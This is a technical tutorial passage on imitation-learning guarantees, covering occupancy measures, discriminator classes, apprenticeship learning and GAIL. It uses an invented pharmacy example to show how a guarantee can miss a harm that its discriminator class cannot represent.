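# Imitation Learning Guarantees and the Costs Their Discriminator Cannot Represent

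## Imitation learning, costs and discriminators

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recorded demonstrations by a person or program that already performs it well. This person or program is called the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"), and the trained policy is called the imitator. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual motive, which is that people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program. One of its early examples is ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to turn camera images into driving actions.

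In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add a second motive for imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, a designer writes a numerical score and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Good scores are hard to write, and with a poor one the algorithm may find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Demonstrations seem to remove this difficulty because nobody has to write a score.

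Many proofs that an imitator does about as well as its demonstrator hold only for cost functions in a set chosen beforehand, so they don't cover harms that those functions can't measure. Osa and colleagues divide imitation learning into behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's behaviour directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the hidden objective behind it. The proofs grew mostly out of inverse reinforcement learning, which has to consider a range of possible objectives. The chosen set comes from that range.

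### States, actions and costs

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

An invented pharmacy assistant program gives an example simple enough to check by hand. One order arrives at each step. Half of all orders are for high-risk drugs, and nothing the assistant does affects which order comes next. The state is the order's risk, high or low. The assistant's two actions are to dispense the order after a double-check or to dispense it without one. A policy is therefore two numbers, the probability of double-checking a high-risk order and the probability of double-checking a low-risk one.

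A cost assigns each pair of state and action a number that someone wants to keep low. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Papers use either one, and the results are equivalent. Here, "harm" means the particular cost that the discriminator might not cover. In the pharmacy, the harm is 1 when a high-risk order goes out without a double-check, and 0 otherwise.

Costs arise at every step, and the usual way to add them up is discounting, which multiplies a cost t steps from now by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next few steps matter, and later steps count for much more as γ approaches 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the total stays finite even when the task never ends, provided that the individual rewards are bounded.

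The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, call this sum the effective planning horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that carry weight. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. A thesis, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), interprets discounting as a fixed chance 1−γ that the process stops at each step. The expected cost up to the stop then equals the discounted sum, and the expected time until the stop is about 1/(1−γ) steps. Other work, such as *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), drops the discount factor and counts a fixed number of steps T, which serves as the horizon instead.

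### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each pair of a state and an action, with less weight on later visits. For a policy π it is

ρ(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor (1−γ) makes the entries add up to 1, so that one can read them as shares.

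Once the occupancy measure is known, the cost of a policy is a weighted average:

expected cost per step = Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a), over all pairs (s, a).

The reason is that discounted costs can be added up in two ways. One can add them step by step as they arise, or work out how much discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair, multiply that time by the pair's cost, and sum over all pairs. Both give the same total, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) includes this equality as a lemma for any function of states and actions. Multiplying the average cost per step by 1/(1−γ) gives the total discounted cost.

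Papers normalize this measure differently, which matters when comparing bounds. Xu and colleagues include the factor (1−γ), but Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, omit it, so their measure sums to 1/(1−γ) and their expected costs are totals. At γ = 0.99, the same error is a hundred times larger under the second convention. Expected costs below are averages per step unless the text calls them totals.

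A policy affects its expected cost only through its occupancy measure. An imitator with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure would therefore have the same expected cost as the demonstrator under every cost function, including one that measures the harm. It would also be the same policy, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, according to a theorem Ho and Ermon cite.

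Ho and Ermon give two reasons not to require an exact match between the imitator's and the expert's occupancy measures. First, demonstrations are finite, so in a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in them, and exact matching would forbid the imitator from visiting those pairs merely for lack of data. Second, exact matching imposes one constraint per pair, which is far too many to handle. Practical methods therefore compare the two occupancy measures through a limited set of functions.

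### Features, the discriminator class and the class distance

The oldest way to limit the functions is to choose features. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a state and action. The pharmacy has two, "high-risk" and "double-checked", each equal to 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. A policy's feature expectation is the vector of discounted feature totals it produces on average. Multiplying these totals by 1−γ gives averages per step, which in the pharmacy are the share of orders that are high-risk and the share that the assistant double-checks.

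If a cost is a weighted sum of features, with weight vector w, then its expected value is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations, as Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) show in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected cost for every such w, so we don't need to know the true w.

The discriminator class is the set of functions that a method may use to tell the imitator from the demonstrator. Examples include the weighted sums of chosen features and the functions that a given neural network can compute. The name comes from methods that train two components against each other. Swamy and colleagues describe this training as a game in which one player, the discriminator, chooses a function from the class to make the difference between imitator and demonstrator as large as possible, while the other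 chooses a policy to make it as small as possible. Ho and colleagues reach the same quantity without a game, by asking for a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every cost in a class.

The class distance is the largest difference that any function in the class can produce:

class distance = the maximum, over all f in the class, of (average of f under the imitator − average of f under the demonstrator).

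Each average is taken over the corresponding policy's occupancy measure. The same quantity also appears as an "integral probability metric", for instance in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and as a "neural network distance" in the work of Xu and colleagues. The definition usually includes a small technical condition. Swamy and colleagues assume that the class contains −f whenever it contains f, so that the distance detects a difference in either direction. Xu and colleagues include the zero function, so that the distance is never negative.

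Ho and colleagues show that when the class contains all linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, the class distance is the straight-line distance between the two feature vectors. The maximizing weight vector points along the line from one feature vector to the other.

### The guarantee

With these terms the common form of the guarantee takes two lines:

If the class distance between imitator and demonstrator is at most ε, then for every cost in the discriminator class, the imitator's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most ε.

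The proof takes one step, because the class distance is the largest difference over the whole class and no single member's difference can exceed it. For total discounted cost, ε becomes ε/(1−γ). Gammelli and colleagues prove the linear version with one inequality, which bounds the gap in value by the distance between the feature expectations when the weights have length at most 1.

The argument does not depend on how the imitator was produced or what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, so the guarantee covers any cost in the class, even one the demonstrator never thought of. However, the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator's behavior. If the demonstrator often causes some harm, an imitator that causes it just as often still satisfies the guarantee.

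The second line applies only to costs in the class. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explicitly assumes that the cost is in the class before it bounds the gap. Swamy and colleagues describe a class that includes the demonstrator's objective, and Ho and colleagues assume at the outset that the true cost belongs to the class. Ho and Ermon list this condition as a drawback of the approach, because if the true cost is outside the class, an imitator can do better than the demonstrator on every cost in the class and still be a different policy.

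Xu and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the class contains only constant functions. A constant has the same average under every policy, so the class distance is zero for any imitator, even though the gap in real performance may be large. A small ε is therefore uninformative unless one knows which class was used to measure it, and two systems with the same ε under different classes may have very different guarantees.

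### A pharmacy with a perfect score

Nobody would choose a class of constants. The pharmacy shows the same failure with a class that looks reasonable.

The demonstrator, an experienced pharmacist, double-checks every high-risk order and no others. The discriminator is linear in the two features, "high-risk" and "double-checked", and its weight vector has length at most 1. The mix of orders is the same at every step, so discounting does not affect the feature averages, which are both 0.5 for the demonstrator. Here is how the demonstrator's policy compares with three possible imitators.

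| Orders that the policy double-checks | Average of "high-risk" | Average of "double-checked" | Class distance from the demonstrator | Unchecked high-risk orders, as a share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk only (the demonstrator) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Low-risk only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

The class can detect some failures. An imitator that never double-checks is at distance 0.5, so a method that minimises the distance would move away from it. But the imitator in the last row handles every order in the opposite way to the pharmacist, and its distance is exactly zero. With this imitator, unchecked high-risk orders rise from 0% to 50% of all orders, and the total discounted harm at γ = 0.99 rises from 0 to 50.

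The guarantee still holds in the last row, with ε = 0. For example, a cost of 1 for every double-check, which measures staff time, is in the class, and its expected value is 0.5 for both the imitator and the pharmacist. A manager can therefore rely on the guarantee for staff time, but not for unchecked high-risk orders, because a cost on those orders is not in the class.

Every weighted sum of the two features has the same average under both policies. The pharmacist's orders are an even mix of double-checked high-risk orders and unchecked low-risk orders. A weighted sum's values on these two kinds of order add up to the weight on "high-risk" plus the weight on "double-checked". The imitator's orders are an even mix of unchecked high-risk orders and double-checked low-risk orders, and the values on these add up to the same total. The harm's values add up to 0 on the pharmacist's two kinds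 of order but 1 on the imitator's, so no weights, however large, can reproduce the harm, even with an added constant.

More demonstrations would not help either, because the averages in the table are already exact. The designer also included both features that the harm depends on, the order's risk and the double-check, but the class has no function that combines them so that it is high when an order is both high-risk and unchecked. Even when a system's features include every factor in a harm, a reader still has to ask whether the class can combine them in the way that the harm does.

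## Which costs are covered when features are matched

The pharmacy's two features did not rule out an assistant that handled every order the wrong way round. For methods that match feature expectations, anyone can check for this kind of gap before training, because a short formula describes every cost the guarantee covers.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents the best-known of these methods. Its main example is highway driving, where it is easier to list what matters, such as following distance, speed and choice of lane, than to decide how much each one counts. The paper therefore assumes that there are k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

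### From matched features to matched reward

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ for the imitator's. For any weights w,

|w·μ − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ − μ_E‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The left-hand side is the difference in total reward. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product w·v of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. With w of length at most 1 and feature vectors within ε of each other, this is the linear form of the guarantee.

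Suppose the imitator's two features differ from the demonstrator's by 0.03 and −0.04, a distance of 0.05. Under the weights (0.6, 0.8), the rewards differ by only 0.014 because the two errors partly cancel. Under (0.6, −0.8), the errors add up to a difference of 0.05, the largest that any weights of length 1 can produce.

The guarantee therefore covers every cost of the form

c(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + b, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and any constant b,

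where φ(s, a) is the list of feature values. The constant does not affect the comparison. A longer weight vector does not put a cost outside the guarantee altogether. It multiplies the bound, so a cost whose weight vector has length 5 can differ by up to 5ε.

Abbeel and Ng note that their paper uses two different limits on the weights. Their theorems assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, but their algorithm allows any weight vector of Euclidean length at most 1, which is a larger set. With 100 equally weighted features, each weight can be at most 0.01 under the limit on the sum and 0.1 under the limit on the length. The inequality above requires only the limit on length, so matching the features covers all costs with weights in the larger set.

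### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's main algorithm, the max-margin version, builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the largest possible margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the weights as a reward, compute the best policy for it by reinforcement learning, add that policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

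Step 2 solves the same problem as a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. One group contains only the demonstrator's feature vector, and the other contains the vectors of the policies found so far. The online essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the weights as a classifier that can distinguish the demonstrator from every policy in the collection. Later papers call this a discriminator. The weights need not resemble the demonstrator's real ones, which Abbeel and Ng do not claim to recover.

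When the loop stops, for every w in the ball (the set of weight vectors of length at most 1), some policy in the collection earns at least the demonstrator's reward minus ε. Which policy does so depends on w, which is unknown. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, and Abbeel and Ng show that inspecting k+1 of them is enough. Another option is a mixture, which draws one policy at random at the start and follows it from then on. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of its members' feature expectations, weighted by their probabilities, so one can choose the probabilities to bring this average as close as possible to μ_E.

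The simpler projection version needs no support vector machine. It tracks only the feature vector of the current mixture and uses the vector from that point to μ_E as the next reward. After computing the best policy for this reward, it moves to the point nearest to μ_E on the line from the current point to the new policy's feature vector.

In the pharmacy example, this takes one round. The algorithm starts with an assistant that never double-checks, whose feature averages are (0.5, 0). The pharmacist's are (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the first from the second gives the reward weights (0, 0.5), which reward only double-checks. The best policy for this reward is to double-check everything, which has averages (0.5, 1). The pharmacist's averages are the midpoint between (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), so the algorithm stops with a distance of zero. Its output chooses with equal probability between an assistant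 that always double-checks and one that never does.

On average, unchecked high-risk orders are then 25% of all orders, against the pharmacist's 0%. Any pharmacy that installs the assistant will have a rate of either 0% or 50%, depending on the coin. The guarantee concerns expected values, which do not reflect this variation.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to turn any mixture of policies into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there, with later visits discounted. In the pharmacy, the single policy double-checks each order with probability one half, whatever the risk. Every pharmacy now gets the same assistant, but 25% of all orders are still high-risk and unchecked.

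### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ).

Here ε is an error in total discounted reward. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, later found that the projection version is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general procedure from 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The known analysis of that method removes the logarithm from the bound on the number of rounds. For k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is about 4,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Zahavy and colleagues also add "away steps", which take probability away from policies that did not help. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), although the rate depends on the geometry of the achievable feature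 vectors and could be slow. Far fewer rounds may be enough in practice, since Abbeel and Ng ran 30 in their driving experiment.

The number of demonstrations is a separate matter, because μ_E has to come from data. To keep the total error within ε with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

independent demonstrations. For k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 2,000 and the logarithm is ln 400, or about 5.99, which makes about 12,000 demonstrations. At γ = 0.9 no two policies can differ by more than 10 in total reward under the theorem's limit on the weights, so these 12,000 demonstrations reduce the error to a tenth of the possible range. Halving ε would take four times as many. Each demonstration also needs some length. Cutting it off after 44 steps changes a feature total by at most 0.1, and at that length the data come to about half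 a million steps.

The factor k appears in the formula because the guarantee covers the whole ball of weights. The proof first bounds the sampling error on each feature separately. Errors on k features can combine into a vector √k times as long as the largest of them, so each error has to be √k times smaller. That takes k times as many demonstrations, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number. If the guarantee only has to cover costs whose absolute weights sum to at most 1, it is enough for the largest single error to be small. The factor k then disappears, and about 1,200 demonstrations are enough.

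Abbeel and Ng's own driving experiment used far less data than their theorem needs to give a useful guarantee. For each of five driving styles, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes, and the algorithm learned from that single recording. However, the paper also reports several of the measured features, which can be compared directly. In the style called "nasty", where the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy. Lane use matched less closely, with the demonstrator spending 47% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 58%. On the six reported features alone, the distance between the two vectors is about 0.19, more than ten times the gap on collisions. So when the harm is itself one of the features, its measured gap is more informative than the class distance.

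### What is gained by knowing the signs

An imitator that matches the demonstrator's features performs close to the demonstrator's level, even when that level is poor. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats this as a drawback. Designers often know which features matter and also whether each is good or bad. For example, they know that collisions are bad and that speed, other things being equal, is good. Syed and Schapire therefore define every feature so that more of it is better, and restrict the weights to a simplex, meaning that they are nonnegative and sum to 1.

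They treat the contest between policy and discriminator as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and let the discriminator choose only weights from the simplex. The value of the game is

v* = max over policies of ( min over weights of w·(μ − μ_E) ).

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the learner knew the weights before choosing a policy, and the best policy for a known reward is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

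Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's features with the demonstrator's. It then multiplies every weight by a factor, which is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the demonstrator on that feature, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Weight gradually moves to the features on which recent policies fell short. After the last round the output is an even mixture of all the policies found. With enough rounds and demonstrations, and with high probability, it satisfies

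imitator's total reward ≥ demonstrator's total reward + v* − ε.

This bound is one-sided, so the imitator may do much better than the demonstrator. The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) attributes the saving to the simplex together with the multiplicative updates. The saving matters mainly when there are many features. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and smaller errors ignored, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 9,300 rounds for 10 features and 28,000 for 1,000 features, while the Frank–Wolfe bound for the ball rises from 4,000 to 400,000.

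Syed and Schapire tested both approaches in a small driving simulator in 2007. One demonstrator drove at top speed without regard to other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied all of this behavior, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm produced a medium-speed policy with no collisions and no off-road driving.

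The imitator improved on the fast driver by more than the theorem guaranteed. The value v* is positive only if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature at once, and no policy can go faster than a driver already at top speed. So v* was zero, and the theorem guaranteed only that the imitator would do about as well as the demonstrator.

The same thing happens in the pharmacy if the designer declares double-checks to be good. The best policy in every round is to double-check every order, and the harm falls to zero. The guarantee is much weaker than this result. No policy can change the share of high-risk orders, so all the weight can go on that feature, which keeps v* at zero. The bound then guarantees only that the assistant double-checks at least about half of all orders, and an assistant can satisfy it by double-checking only the low-risk ones.

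If the designer deletes "high-risk" from the list, v* rises to 0.5 per step. The assistant must then double-check all but a share ε of orders, so the share of orders that are both high-risk and unchecked is also at most ε. The shorter list of features gives a better guarantee here because no policy could affect the deleted feature.

Relying on known signs also has a drawback. Staff time, at a cost of 1 per double-check, was in the class when the weights could have either sign. When the weights are restricted to the simplex, it has the wrong sign, and it doubles from 0.5 to 1 without violating anything. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. But a single such pair keeps v* at zero, since no policy can beat the demonstrator on both.

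### One objective, two sets of weights

Ho and colleagues show that both approaches minimise the class distance and differ only in the costs over which they take the maximum. With the ball, the class distance is the straight-line distance. With the simplex, every cost in the class is a weighted average of the k feature costs. Because an average cannot exceed its largest member, the class distance is the largest amount by which the imitator exceeds the demonstrator on any single feature cost.

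| | Ball of weights | Simplex of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed weights | Either sign, length at most 1 | Zero or positive, sum equal to 1 |
| Class distance | Straight-line distance between feature vectors | Largest excess on one feature cost |
| Can the distance be negative? | No | Yes, if the imitator is better on every feature |
| Imitator compared with demonstrator | About as good and about as bad | At least about as good |
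| If the designer gets a sign wrong | No effect | The guarantee does not cover the cost |

If an imitator exceeds its demonstrator by 0.1 on each of 100 feature costs, its class distance is 0.1 with the simplex and 1 with the ball. For a harm that is just one of these features, the simplex distance equals the excess, while the ball distance is ten times too large.

### The scale of the features

The limit on the length of w matters because the error ε is a fixed amount, while the length of w depends on the units the designer happened to use for the features. This is the condition readers most easily miss, because multiplying a reward by a constant does not change which policy is best.

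*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) shows how much can go wrong with only two features. Both true weights are √2/2, so the weight vector has length 1. On feature 1, the demonstrator's total is 0 and the imitator's is −ε. On feature 2, both have the same positive total p. (The paper prints 0 for the imitator's total on feature 2, but its next formula is correct only if that total is p.) The demonstrator's and imitator's feature vectors are therefore exactly ε apart.

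Now suppose that the true reward uses other units, so that it multiplies feature 1 by λ₁ and feature 2 by λ₂. The imitator's total reward, divided by the demonstrator's, is

1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/p.

With ε = 0.1 and p = 1, the imitator earns 90% of the demonstrator's reward when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, and zero reward when λ₁ is ten times λ₂. When λ₁ is a hundred times λ₂, the imitator's reward is −9 times the demonstrator's, and this ratio keeps falling without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows.

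Neu and Szepesvári conclude that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the method's scaling of the features matches the true one. With mismatched scaling, the inequality still holds but is no longer useful. Rescaling the features amounts to rescaling the weights, and with λ₁ = 100 and λ₂ = 1 the weight vector has a length of about 71. The bound on the difference in reward is therefore 7.1 instead of 0.1, and the actual difference reaches it, while the demonstrator's entire reward is only 0.7. Dividing the weights by 71 would return their length to 1 and the difference to 0.1, but it would also shrink the demonstrator's reward to 0.01, so the ratio of the learner's reward to the demonstrator's would still be −9.

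In a small grid-world experiment, they also used a random matrix to mix five features. This changed the features' units and combinations, but the true reward was still a weighted sum of them. The max-margin algorithm's average error rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while the best version of their own gradient method stayed below 0.01. This is weaker evidence than the calculation, because the max-margin errors on the original features had a standard deviation of 0.148, much larger than the rise. The error also measured how far the policy's actions differed from the demonstrator's, and two policies can act differently and still earn the same reward.

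Rare harms cause the same problem in any units. Suppose another feature equals 1 when an order leaves the pharmacy with the wrong label, and the pharmacist makes this mistake once in a thousand orders. A cost of 1 per wrong label is in the class, but if ε is 0.05 per step, the imitator may still mislabel up to 51 orders in a thousand, 51 times the pharmacist's rate.

The designer can correct this by giving the feature the value 100 when the label is wrong. The same ε then allows at most half an extra wrong label per thousand orders. But Abbeel and Ng's sampling argument assumes features between 0 and 1, and a feature that runs up to 100 would require 10,000 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. An inequality that accounts for the rarity of the mistake would require fewer. Even so, a small ε is demanding on a feature with a large scale, though it may guarantee very little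 about a rare event if the scale is ordinary.

### What to note down from a theorem

A reader should copy out the exact definition of every feature before looking at ε. The guarantee covers a harm only if the harm is, at least approximately, a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Abbeel and Ng allow for a small remainder, but the error is then larger. The names of the features are not enough to check this, as the "high-risk" and "double-checked" examples showed.

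The theorem may limit the weights' length or the sum of their absolute values. It may also restrict their signs, as the simplex does by ruling out negative weights. In that case, the theorem covers a harm only if none of its weights is negative when the harm is written with the theorem's sign convention for costs or rewards.

Finally, the reader needs to know the units of each feature and whether ε refers to a discounted total or an average per step. The reader can then work out what ε allows for a particular cost and compare it with the demonstrator's level of that cost.

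Suppose a double-check takes four minutes and the pharmacy's manager has a guarantee for the ball with ε = 0.05 per step. Staff time in minutes has weight 0 on "high-risk" and 4 on "double-checked", so its weight vector has length 4 and the guarantee allows up to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 extra minutes per order. That is a possible increase of 10% over the pharmacist's average of two minutes per order.

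## Which costs are covered when the discriminator is a neural network

A linear discriminator can only add up the features it receives, which is why one using the pharmacy's two features missed the unchecked high-risk orders. A neural network can also combine its inputs nonlinearly, so it covers more costs. But a list of features no longer shows which costs are covered, and the guarantee is weak for any cost that the network can represent only with large weights.

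### Training against a discriminator network

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the discriminator, which takes a state and an action and outputs a number D(s, a) between 0 and 1. This number estimates the probability that the pair came from the imitator and not from the demonstrator. Both networks train on the same expression:

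average of log D(s, a) under the imitator + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) under the demonstrator − λ·H(π).

H(π), the entropy, measures how random the policy's actions are, and the designer chooses how much weight λ to give it. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the expression and the policy to lower it, in a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, so that D rises on the imitator's pairs and falls on the demonstrator's.
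3. Treat log D(s, a) as a cost and take one reinforcement learning step to reduce it. A limit on the size of this step keeps noise in the estimates from throwing the policy off course.

The cost log D is close to 0 for pairs typical of the imitator and very negative for pairs typical of the demonstrator, so the imitator lowers its cost by behaving more like the demonstrator.

Suppose first that the discriminator can be any function at all. For a fixed policy π, the best choice is then

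D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the imitator and the demonstrator. With this D, the first two terms of the expression equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. The divergence is zero only when the two measures are identical. If λ is zero and training succeeds completely, the imitator therefore has the demonstrator's expected cost under every cost function.

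The pharmacy example shows why it matters whether the discriminator can be any function. The assistant that double-checks only low-risk orders has no state-action pair in common with the pharmacist, so an unrestricted discriminator can separate the two perfectly. The divergence then takes its largest possible value, which is log 2, or about 0.69, in Xu and colleagues' definition. A discriminator with no hidden layer passes a weighted sum of "high-risk" and "double-checked" through an S-shaped function to get a number between 0 and 1. Both policies have the same feature averages, so this discriminator does best by outputting ½ for every order. The cost log D is then the same for every action, and changing the policy would not lower it.

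One hidden unit is enough to correct this. A unit that computes max(0, high-risk − double-checked) represents the harm exactly, because it outputs 1 for a high-risk order without a double-check and 0 for the other three kinds of order.

### How the regulariser selects the costs

Ho and Ermon derive their method from inverse reinforcement learning, and the derivation shows where a set of costs comes in. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost that is low for the demonstrator and high for other policies. With a free choice of cost and a finite dataset it overfits easily, so they subtract a penalty ψ(c), called the regulariser, from the score of each cost c. They then prove that reinforcement learning on the resulting cost produces the policy that minimises

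ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = the maximum, over all costs c, of (imitator's expected cost − demonstrator's expected cost − ψ(c)).

Every choice of ψ gives a different way of comparing occupancy measures.

| Penalty ψ(c) | Costs with a finite penalty | What the policy minimises, apart from the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every cost | All | A quantity that is infinite unless the occupancy measures match exactly |
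| 0 inside a chosen class, infinite outside it | Only those in the class | The class distance |
| An average over the demonstrator's data | All that are negative everywhere | The Jensen–Shannon divergence |

The middle row is apprenticeship learning, where the chosen class can be Abbeel and Ng's ball of weights or Syed and Schapire's simplex. The last row is generative adversarial imitation learning, which allows only negative costs. This restriction excludes little, because subtracting a large enough constant makes any bounded cost negative without changing how policies compare.

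Ho and Ermon use the middle row to explain why apprenticeship learning can fail to imitate. The method first encodes the demonstrator's behaviour as a single cost from the class, then uses reinforcement learning to recover the behaviour from that cost. If no cost in the class explains the behaviour well, reinforcement learning cannot recover it. They consider linear classes too restrictive in many cases, unless the features are very carefully designed.

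The 2016 experiments fit this explanation. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, apprenticeship learning with either linear class consistently did worse than random actions. The adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder physics tasks. But each score measures the task's own cost, so the results give no direct evidence about a harm that someone names later.

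The discriminator in these experiments was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Such a network cannot represent every function, so the Jensen–Shannon argument does not apply to it directly. Xu and colleagues propose treating the trained policy as one that minimises the class distance over the functions the network can compute.

The numbers in a training log do not directly measure this class distance, for two reasons. First, the class distance compares plain averages of D, while the training objective compares averages of logarithms, so a low training loss is not itself a value of ε. Second, the class distance is a maximum over the whole class, so any one discriminator gives only a lower bound on it. Gradient steps may not find the function that attains the maximum, so a discriminator that cannot separate the two policies may just be badly trained.

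### From recorded data to the true distance

Even a correctly computed distance comes from a finite set of demonstrations. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies when the distance on the data is close to the true one. The paper uses long-run averages without discounting and requires the class to contain −f whenever it contains f.

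Suppose there are n recordings of T steps each. With probability at least 1−δ, the trained policy's true distance from the demonstrator exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most a training error plus a term of order

B · √( (log N + log(1/δ)) / (nT/ζ) ).

Here B is the largest absolute value of any function in the class. N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within a small tolerance, so richer classes have a larger N. The factor ζ reduces the number of steps because neighbouring steps in a recording resemble each other and carry less information than independent samples. Chen and colleagues handle this dependence by cutting each recording into blocks and treating every second block as nearly independent, which works only if the influence of past steps on the demonstrator's process fades exponentially.

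For a network with L layers of width d and suitably limited weights, log N is of order d²L times a logarithm, where d²L is roughly the number of weights. Three layers of width 100 give d²L = 30,000. If we ignore the theorem's unspecified constants, 30 million effectively independent steps reduce the error to about 0.11.

This theorem alone does not bound any particular harm. Its conclusion concerns only the distance, and it does not assume that the demonstrator's true reward belongs to the class. Xu and colleagues point out that it gives no bound on the gap in value between the two policies. With their class of constant functions, a single recording is enough to give the true distance, but that distance is always zero, however much harm the imitator does.

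Chen and colleagues similarly warn that when the class consists of relatively small networks, the distance can be small even though the two policies are not close. A small distance does mean that the policies are nearly the same if the class contains every function whose value changes no faster than its input. A reader concerned about a particular harm therefore needs a second result that connects that harm to the class.

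### The span and the compatible coefficient

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues makes this connection with two definitions. The span of the discriminator class consists of all functions of the form

c₀ + c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + cₙDₙ,

where the Dᵢ are members of the class and the weights cᵢ can be any numbers. The compatible coefficient of a reward r is the smallest total |c₁| + … + |cₙ| with which such a sum can equal r. The constant c₀ is free. If r lies in the span, then with probability at least 1−δ,

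demonstrator's total reward − imitator's total reward ≤ (compatible coefficient of r) / (1−γ) × (policy-class error + estimation error + training error).

The three errors together bound the class distance. To complete the proof, we write r as a constant plus a weighted sum of functions Dᵢ in the class. The constant contributes the same amount to both policies, so the difference in their average rewards is a weighted sum of gaps, one for each Dᵢ. No gap is larger than the class distance, so this difference is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the class distance. The factor 1/(1−γ) converts the average per step into a discounted total.

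This theorem covers more costs than the basic guarantee, which covers only members of the discriminator class. It also bounds a cost outside the class if some weighted combination of members equals that cost, but the bound grows with the weights. Negating a reward to get a cost doesn't change the coefficient, so the theorem applies to harms too.

Suppose the pharmacy's designer adds a third feature, "high-risk and checked", which is 1 when an order is high-risk and the assistant double-checks it. The discriminator class now consists of the three features, their negatives and the zero function. The harm is in the span:

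harm = "high-risk" − "high-risk and checked".

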